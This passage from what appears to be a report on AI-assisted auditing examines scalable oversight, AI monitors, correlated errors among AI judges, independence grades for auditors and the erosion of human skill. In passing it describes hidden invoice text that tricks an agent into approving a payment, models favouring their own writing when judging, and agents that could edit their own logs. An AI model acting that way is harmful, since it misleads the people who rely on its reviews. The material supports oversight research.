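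The critic need not be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that scored 40% on competition mathematics wrote critiques for one that scored 71.67%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75%, equivalent to two more correct answers out of 60. But the stronger model used the critiques to revise its own work, so the result doesn't show that a weak critic can alert a person when a strong model is wrong.

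Experiments with people have been less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions that GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered correctly 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, so a method of oversight has to beat that to be worth the effort. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

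### Two AIs that argue before a judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. One model might argue that a company should pay an invoice, and the other that it shouldn't. Each can respond to the other's earlier arguments. If developers use debate for training, they reward the winning model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood.

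The human judge doesn't have to solve the problem alone but must follow the argument well enough to pick the right side. That may become impossible once both debaters reason better than the judge, and a liar can win by being more convincing, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test with people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The first figure was low partly because the researchers designed the study so that about half the participants would start with a mistaken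 belief about the subject. When a single model argued for one answer, which was sometimes the wrong one, accuracy didn't improve.

The improvement is probably real, but the final score is still low. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and 53 correct answers out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. Groups of judges who combined their answers in a weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

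Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would make debate much cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found no comparable gain in most of their tests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar models, judges who started in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

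Long debates may also be unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave the judge most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### A weaker model in charge of a stronger one

A company may have good evidence that an older, less capable model is trustworthy and much less evidence about its successor. It could have the older model supervise the new one and, if that goes well, let the new one supervise the model after that. People would have to check the first model themselves, then decide at each step whether the next one is trustworthy enough to supervise. A mistake at any step would make all the later steps less reliable.

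Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work, using four games in which a weaker AI system tries to oversee a stronger one. The systems' general ability was measured in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. With a gap of 400 points, at which a chess player would expect to score about 91% against the weaker opponent, oversight succeeded at these rates:

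| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the stronger system improves. Games are a crude model of workplace supervision, where the supervisor can ask for documents or delay a decision. But based on these figures, a company should keep the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system small, and shouldn't assume a method that works for one task will work for another.

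### Monitors that escalate to people

A monitor can also stop an agent before it takes a risky action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which OpenAI released for its coding agent in April 2026. Users previously had to either approve the agent's actions frequently or give it full access. Now a separate agent can approve or deny any action that would take the coding agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely.

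Other designs send the hardest cases to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would have a named person decide each escalated case, let that person reverse the software's decisions, and require a record of every decision. It would also allow a rule requiring the monitor to run on a different model from the agent.

In such a system, people still have to set the boundary, decide the escalated cases, and review some of the cases the monitor approved. They may neglect the approved cases because nothing draws attention to them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the monitor escalates 100. Reviewing those 100 at five minutes each takes one person a full working day. If 20 of the 9,900 approved actions were harmful, a second person who checked 100 of the 9,900 at random would have only an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one.

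### What the audit regulator accepts

Audit firms are already allowed to have one AI system review another. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March for the teams that develop AI tools at audit firms, lists "One LLM [large language model] reviews the work of another" among ways to reduce errors. Depending on the reviewing model's verdict, the system can accept the work, reject it or send it to a person.

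The FRC reasons that different models have different abilities and biases, so one may notice what another missed. It also thinks a model can usefully review its own output if the second prompt gives it different priorities. An audit firm could ask a model to summarise a lease, then ask it to look for terms the summary left out. The guidance gives no figures on how many errors either kind of review catches.

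The FRC does not treat AI review as a replacement for human review. It expects some risk of error to remain whatever the firm does, and it warns reviewers about automation bias. It leaves the amount of human review to professional judgement, and people may review less if the tool has performed well in tests. In one of its examples, a model summarises a company's board minutes, and an auditor still reads the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate.

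That safeguard depends on auditors who can recognise a bad summary. The guidance says reviewers need this competence, but it covers only risks to the quality of individual audits. It mentions the gradual loss of people's knowledge as a separate risk to the organisation, outside its scope. If firms followed the guidance carefully for ten years, they might review each audit properly and still end up with fewer people able to do the reviews.

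### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of improper invoices. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If they always miss the same invoices, both will miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. For anything in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a standard formula:

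share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If both miss rates are 10% and ρ is 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

If there are 1,000 improper invoices, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, but one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's would catch only 45.

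A different formula, from survey sampling, estimates how many independent checkers a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because at this correlation no panel can be worth more than two.

The effective number measures how much a panel gains by averaging its members' votes. It doesn't measure how often they all miss the same fault, which matters more if any one member can raise an alarm. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the example of nine checkers that each miss 10% of faults, with a pairwise correlation of about 0.44. Any two would both miss 4.9% of faults. If the correlation comes from blind spots that every checker shares, all nine would miss 4.6%. If it comes from some faults being harder to spot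 than others, all nine might miss only 0.9%. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by comparing checkers two at a time, so they need to test three or more together.

If any checker can raise an alarm, their false positives also accumulate. Nine independent checkers that each wrongly flag 2% of proper invoices will together flag about 17% of them. Correlated checkers would flag fewer, since they would often be wrong about the same invoices.

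### How similar are models' mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers.

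In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

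In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran a larger panel on the same kind of task. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on judges that checked labels for products sold online.

| Study | AI judges | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.0–2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |

The result for 32 judges is based only on whether each answer was right or wrong. By other measures, which also include how closely the panel's answers matched the spread of human opinion, the same panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 6.5 people.

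A panel worth two or three judges can still be useful. The product-labelling panel did better than any of its members. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better, but a company may not know which model is best until it has tested them all on cases with known answers.

People make correlated mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on these tasks, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. But this comparison favours the humans, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, and the estimate for human judges used those same people's answers.

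We can also use the product-labelling study to assess the FRC's advice on using the same model twice. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If those figures held for our invoice checkers, a second checker from the same family would catch 42% of the improper invoices that the first one missed, and one from a different family would catch 59%. So a second check by the same family can be worthwhile, but it would miss more than half of those invoices.

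However, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families may do very little to stop both from accepting the same false claim. They tested pairs drawn from 15 models on simple true-or-false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Using different families cut the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgments, that share rose slightly.

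The formula helps to explain why. If two checkers each miss 10% of improper invoices, cutting their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing one checker with a model that misses 5%, while leaving the correlation at 0.36, reduces that share to 2.9%. A company choosing a second checker should therefore consider how often it is wrong as well as who made it.

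Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models also tend to make more similar mistakes. This is a problem because people rely more on AI checkers as models become too capable for people to check unaided. But better models also make fewer mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 2% of problems, with a correlation of 0.8, would both miss the same 1.6%. That is better than the 4.6% for two that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.4.

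A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Our company could ask each checker whether the goods arrived before the payment and, separately, whether they arrived after it. This won't catch a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

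None of these studies tested models on audit work. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is partly a matter of opinion, whereas an invoice either matches the delivery note or doesn't. The correlations for invoices could be higher or lower.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed in September 2026 that every audit of an AI agent should include three independence grades, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover who controls the auditor, what components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

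| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the agent? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits to a record |
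| 3 | An outsider that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI components, and no data feed | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 0 overall if it used the agent's model to read the agent's account of its own work.

Suppose our company's internal auditors check the invoice agent with a second agent that runs on the same model and reads logs the provider could edit. The grades are 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so the overall grade is 0. If a supplier hides text in an invoice that tricks the first agent into approving it, the same text will probably trick the second.

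The company could instead hire an outside firm that uses another vendor's model together with a fixed rule that compares orders, invoices and deliveries. If the agent also runs on secure hardware and its records are signed and tamper-evident, the grades are 2, 3 and 3, and the overall grade is 2. The fixed rule matters because it shares no training data with the agent. It would catch the bill for 48 machines every time, regardless of the hidden text, as long as it received the right documents.

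Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well such arrangements would work. For faults that leave a trace in the logs, an internal team using a second agent would report 5.9% of those the first agent had missed. The outside firm would report at least 77.3% of each type of fault the researchers considered. These figures are calculated from values the researchers chose, not measured. For example, they assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, and that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. With other values they consider, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the 77.3% falls to 45.8% under a less optimistic assumption about the outside firm's software.

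Their most striking comparison also depends on assumed values. An outside firm using the agent's own model family scores 8.9% on its worst type of fault, while an internal team with a different model and better evidence scores 51.6%. This suggests that a company could gain more from changing the software than from changing who does the audit. But the only measured input comes from Kohli's panel of nine models, which judged sentences, not invoices.

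If someone can rewrite a log without leaving a trace, an auditor who relies on that log can't detect the change, however good the auditor's model is. Tamper-resistant logs, like those proposed for monitoring systems in 2002, would therefore help.

The overall grade can also mislead. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 gets a lower overall grade than an outside firm with three 2s, although the researchers' model predicts that the internal team would do better on its worst type of fault. Readers therefore need all three grades. The grades also don't show whether the evidence is complete. A perfectly secure record of 41,200 payments still lacks the 60 payments that never reached it, so Ghanem and Al-Bander would also require a statement of what each important record covers and leaves out.

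No grade would qualify an AI system to give the audit opinion. A named person would have to sign it and have the authority to refuse to sign.

### Does the comparison with human auditors hold?

Much of what threatens human auditors' independence has a close parallel in AI. A client and its auditor who use the same monitoring product may both miss employees who get their roles through a domain group. Two companies that license the same model have a similar but less visible problem. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that they can have separate managers, budgets and engineers and still have the same blind spots. Even models from different vendors may have learned from much of the same public text.

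Engineers who install a vendor's monitor are in a similar position to the auditors who inherited a colleague's charts and were about half as likely to want more testing, but apparently nobody has tested whether engineers respond the same way. An agent's summary of its own work is like a manager's note giving "business need" as the reason. It may be true, but the auditor needs a record that the agent couldn't have written or edited.

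The fees and career concerns that can bias a human auditor don't apply to an AI model, and it won't soften a finding to avoid an awkward conversation with the finance director. The company that sells the model might still want to please the client, so it matters who controls the auditor. A developer could also accidentally train a reviewer to be lenient, for example by rewarding it whenever users like its reviews.

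The self-review threat partly applies to AI systems, but for a reason other than protecting a reputation. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research in which a model acting as a judge recognised its own writing and scored it higher than other models' writing. An accounting firm might respond to a self-review threat by bringing in a different team, but that wouldn't solve this problem if the new team used the same model.

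The biggest difference is that people can test a model repeatedly. A company could give its AI reviewer 500 invoices with 50 planted errors every night, and again after each update, whereas a human auditor would recognise the invoices by the second night. In DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, which prohibited human help, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. Within a week, an audit firm could learn what share of planted errors its tools catch, while researchers who study restatements have to wait years.

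Repeated testing can measure independence as well as accuracy. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the errors that a particular agent makes with how often it misses errors from elsewhere:

ratio = miss rate on the agent's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently

Suppose the reviewer misses 30 of 100 errors that our invoice agent made, but only 10 of 100 that the company's accountants planted. The ratio is 3, which suggests that the reviewer and the agent share blind spots. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence. This comparison works only if the two sets of errors are equally hard to detect. If the accountants planted obvious mistakes, the ratio would be high even for an independent reviewer. The result also applies only to the versions tested, so the company would have to repeat the test when either model changes.

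Human checkers have never been fully independent either. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people separately wrote 27 versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs were hard for everyone. A fair test would compare two AI systems with the two people who would otherwise do the checking, not with two perfectly independent judges.

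Even two fully independent systems can make the same mistake if they check against the same bad rule. If a dishonest manager has set the alert threshold too high, an AI reviewer from another vendor and a fixed-rule check would both correctly report that no payment had crossed it. Someone has to ask why the threshold is so high. Ghanem argues that people should keep the final say over what the rules require, responsibility for the results, and the power to shut the system down.

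## What keeps human auditors able and free to disagree with the system?

Auditors can keep their ability to disagree with software if they regularly do some checks without it and someone tests how well they perform. They are freer to disagree if the organisation they check can't choose, pay or dismiss them. A large randomised experiment supports changing who hires and pays auditors, whereas the case for regular practice rests on theory, observational studies and the rules of other professions.

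### Why better software can leave weaker auditors

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The model could describe an audit team that looks for errors in invoices. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

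The team has three sources of evidence: what an untrained person would notice, its own trained skill, and the software. Gan and Gan measure all three on one scale, so they can add them up:

d′² = untrained evidence + skill + software

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here d′ measures how well the team can tell a bad invoice from a good one, and Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The 1.645 keeps false positives at 5% of good invoices, because without a limit a team could catch every error by flagging every invoice.

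The formula shows why skill becomes less valuable as software gets stronger. Suppose untrained evidence is worth 0.25 and weak software adds 2.25. If the team raises its skill from 0.48 to 5.12, its detection rate rises from 53% to 87%. If strong software adds 16 instead, the same improvement raises detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%.

Practice is expensive, because an auditor who traces invoices by hand gets through fewer of them. An organisation that weighs this cost against the harm from missed errors will therefore keep less practice as its software improves. Gan and Gan calculated what such an organisation would do with three checkers:

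| Software | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with software | Caught when software first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

For the strongest software, the last column is much higher than the one before it because the organisation starts retraining as soon as the software fails. On the first day, its staff do little better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6%.

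This organisation isn't being careless. In the model, the software is unavailable 20% of the time. Even including these outages, the organisation with the strongest software misses only 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During outages, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether people care about the average audit or the worst one, since a shareholder in a company audited during an outage gains little from the lower average.

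A regulator could require auditors to keep enough skill to catch at least half the errors during any outage. In the model, this would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strongest software and would not change them for the other two. That organisation's total costs, including the harm from missed errors, would still be a third lower than with the intermediate software. An organisation facing this requirement would therefore have reason to keep its auditors in some practice while still using the better software.

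Organisations that bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the intermediate software, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors at the start of an outage, instead of 50%. Audit firms are probably in this position, because investors suffer most of the loss when an auditor misses a fraud.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

A firm might plan to retrain its auditors if the software ever fails. But suppose that auditors lose 10% of their skill each period, and that new training has no effect until four periods after the failure. If the firm needs a skill level of 1 and starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with:

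1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The 37% refers to auditors' skill at detecting a particular kind of error, not to the number of auditors the firm needs. If the target is to catch half of those errors, the detection formula implies that auditors must be able to catch about 60% on the day the software fails. Each further period of training time would raise the required starting skill by another 11%.

The firm can hold less if it already has trainees who will qualify in time, or if it can bring in outside experts or delay its opinion. It can also accept more false positives for a while. If the organisation with the strongest software let its false positive rate rise from 5% to 20%, its first-day detection would increase from 21.5% to 50.6%, but its staff would have four times as many false alerts to investigate.

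### What would overturn the result?

Gan and Gan chose all these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how fast auditors forget how to trace an invoice. If the skill lasts for years without practice, or if a few hours of training restore it, firms could buy better software without losing much. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear decline in unaided detection, which is a reason not to assume that skill always fades quickly.

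The model also treats skill and software as substitutes. But some tools might make experts more valuable, as when process mining produces a map of 2,550 purchases that only an experienced auditor can interpret, and a firm with such a tool might keep more skill. If the auditors and the software rely on the same faulty records, their evidence also doesn't add together as the formula assumes.

Real firms could also do worse than the model predicts. Managers in the model know that skill is fading and decide how much to keep, but managers at the accounting firm that dropped its fixed-asset software didn't notice the loss. Gan and Gan also assume that errors are no more common during an outage, but a thief who hears about an outage has good reason to act before it ends.

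The reserve calculation assumes that everyone knows when the software has failed, and for auditors this may be the most important assumption. If the software stops reading payments from one bank account in March, the dashboard may stay green and nobody will start retraining. The firm therefore also has to keep testing the software on new cases to discover such failures.

### Rules that require practice

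In some professions, regulators rather than employers set the minimum amount of practice. Airline pilots in the United States can't serve on a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it within the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

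Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flight practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total experience did. This supports requiring recent practice, but pilots who fly by hand more often may already have been good at it. A 2014 simulator study found that pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control better than they retained the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A rule that measures practice by the number of landings may therefore protect manual control, the more durable of the two skills.

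A similar rule for auditors should cover deciding what to investigate as well as matching documents. For example, each auditor might test 20 payments a quarter without the monitoring software, choosing which ones to pursue and tracing them to the bank statement. At half an hour each, this would take ten hours. An auditor who tested fewer than 20 would work under supervision until they had caught up.

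Someone also has to record whether the practice happens. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Auditors can practice outside live audits. According to a 2011 review of medical education, simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. An audit firm could give staff old files with known errors, though it would have to check that the files cover the variety of cases in current audits.

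### Judging before the software answers

Practice won't help if auditors stop using their own judgment whenever the software is running. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect proposals for keeping people mentally engaged while overseeing AI agents. One is to have people record their own decision before they see the AI's. An auditor would read an invoice and its delivery note, enter "pay" or "investigate", and only then see the software's recommendation.

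This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also leaves a record of each disagreement and of who changed their mind. People do the same work whether they agree or disagree with the AI, unlike in the emissions experiment described earlier, where only disagreeing required extra work.

An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which Gan and Gan cite, found that steps that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI. But Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike such systems. The steps also take time. If an auditor had to judge all 2,000 of a day's invoices before seeing the system's results, most of the benefit of automation would be lost, so a firm would have to limit this step to a random sample, perhaps 20 a day. Nor will the step help an auditor who no longer knows what a bad invoice looks like, because the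 judgment they record will be a bad guess.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people review related actions together. An auditor who approves forty access overrides one at a time might accept "business need" as the reason every time, but would probably notice the repetition in a single list. Most of their proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody appears to have compared them in audits.

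### Planted errors and unaided tests

A firm can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in their work. Suppose it adds 20 improper invoices to a month's files and a reviewer catches 11. Her manager could give her a break, different work or more training. The firm must also make sure nobody pays the planted invoices she missed.

Planted errors might also keep a reviewer alert when real ones are rare. But they show only how well she detects the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers might then learn to recognise the planted invoices and neglect the rest.

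A firm can learn more from testing auditors unaided if it also tests the software alone, and then the auditors and software together. In Gan and Gan's example with the intermediate checker, the auditors alone catch 50% of errors. Gan and Gan's formula implies that the software alone would catch 80% and that the two together should catch 91%. If a test finds that the two together catch only 80%, the auditors are adding nothing, even though they can find errors on their own. They may be deferring to the software, or they may be finding the same errors it does.

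The comparison works best when the software gives a score rather than just a pass or fail, because a pass or fail leaves out some of the software's evidence. All three tests also have to count false positives.

Small tests can detect only large differences. With 100 bad invoices and 100 good ones, a firm could tell that the auditors in this example fall far short of catching 90%, but it could not reliably detect the loss of skill over one period. To do that, it would need to combine results from many auditors or wait longer between tests. This is a reason not to judge individuals on a single score.

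### Can staff explain what the AI made?

At companies that develop AI, staff increasingly approve work they didn't write. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper proposes that auditors test whether the people responsible for this work understand it.

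The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, study it, and then call the responsible staff to a meeting at short notice. For up to 90 minutes, the staff would explain how the work functions, why they chose that design and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Together, the staff would have to understand every important part, though they wouldn't have to explain behaviour that nobody in the field understands.

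If they failed, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work until they could show that they understood it. Repeated failures would lead to stricter measures, such as withdrawing affected releases. This automatic pause is the most important part of the proposal because most other safeguards only produce a score, which managers can ignore.

The number of random audits needed to find a failure depends on how common failures are. If staff don't understand 25% of the work, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose some of the work they audit by looking for warning signs, such as large changes that drew few reviewer comments.

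Their evidence that understanding is declining is indirect. They studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level on code with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other code. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the code may also have more routine lines that need no comment, or automated reviewers may be catching the obvious mistakes first.

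No company has piloted these audits. Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to study their work more carefully if they might have to explain it, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues also want to protect individuals from punishment, so that nobody hides what they don't know. Holding the whole team accountable may still be enough to make staff careful, and a pilot could test this.

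Audit firms could adopt the idea with little effort. A partner could ask the person who signed off the test of the supplier rule to explain, without looking at the dashboard, which employees the software doesn't cover. Someone who didn't know about the domain-group gap would not be ready to rely on an empty list of alerts.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret and override the system's output, and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

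Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how people are to keep that competence once AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to verify that they could manage if an automated part of the system were unavailable. An organisation could train its overseers well in 2026, give them no unaided practice for five years and still have their training certificates on file. Research that Gan and Gan cite found that training and instructions have not prevented automation bias, so being aware of it may not help much either. An audit tool may not count as high-risk, in which case these duties would not apply to it.

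### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who is able to disagree with the system may still keep quiet. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an AI system if they benefit when its output is approved, and that employers drop targets that penalize careful checking. Consistently rewarding skepticism can also help, unless most alerts are false, but an outside auditor's largest reward is usually the client's fee.

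Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a change in how auditors are chosen and paid. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors. The average fee was about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

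The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. Researchers randomly put about half under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The factory, about $480 | A central fund, about $900 |
| Independent rechecks | None until a survey near the end | 20% of readings, unannounced |
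| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of factories as meeting the limit for particles in smoke. When independent engineers took the same measurement, 59% of readings were over the limit. Auditors reported 73% of their readings just below the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell there.

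The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones, so the drop wasn't only due to better auditors joining the scheme. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so they didn't need more training to report it honestly.

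Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The estimated fall is about half as large when the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings in the comparison group. The share of readings within the legal limit didn't rise significantly. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the others had less reason to change.

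Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but other things could have changed that year. The reforms probably work best together, because an auditor whose work wasn't rechecked could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

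The rechecks don't need to cover many audits. An audit team could visit at most 15 factories a year. If each factory had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, a team that falsified its readings at all 15 would have a 96% chance of facing at least one recheck.

### How far does the experiment transfer?

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can change what they report, but it didn't involve monitoring software, so it can't show whether independent auditors would notice what software misses or keep their skills.

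Gujarat's old system was also unusually bad, so there was more to improve. The closest parallel in this report is the cheap end of the SOC 2 market, where some audits may also be priced below the cost of honest testing. An established firm with a reputation to protect probably falsifies far less than 29% of its findings, so the same reform would achieve less there.

Rechecks are easier when there is something to measure. Engineers usually returned to a factory within a couple of weeks and took the same sample. A second auditor could similarly check whether 30 laptops are encrypted, or trace 50 payments to the bank. Rechecking whether a company chose a reasonable discount rate is much harder, because two honest experts may disagree. In such cases, a bonus for matching the second auditor's answer could reward agreement instead of accuracy.

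Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than one year. And someone has to act on the reports. Factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, but a company has no such reason to fix problems when a customer files its SOC 2 report without reading it.

Gujarat's regulator has required random assignment since 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The researchers belong to J-PAL's network and 3ie helped fund the experiment, so both organisations have an interest in showing that it influenced policy.

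In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that call for auditors to be randomly assigned and bar them from reviewing their own work. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, and it isn't clear how these fit with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published in Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If owners end up choosing and paying auditors, the rules would lose much of what the experiment tested.

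### Auditing the companies that build frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The auditors would verify what a company claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including AI that it uses only internally.

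The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

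To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the AI companies. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People who moved between an AI company and an audit firm would have to wait before working on audits of AI companies. A body like the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These terms resemble the safeguards in financial auditing, where clients still pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but don't make them a condition of auditing.

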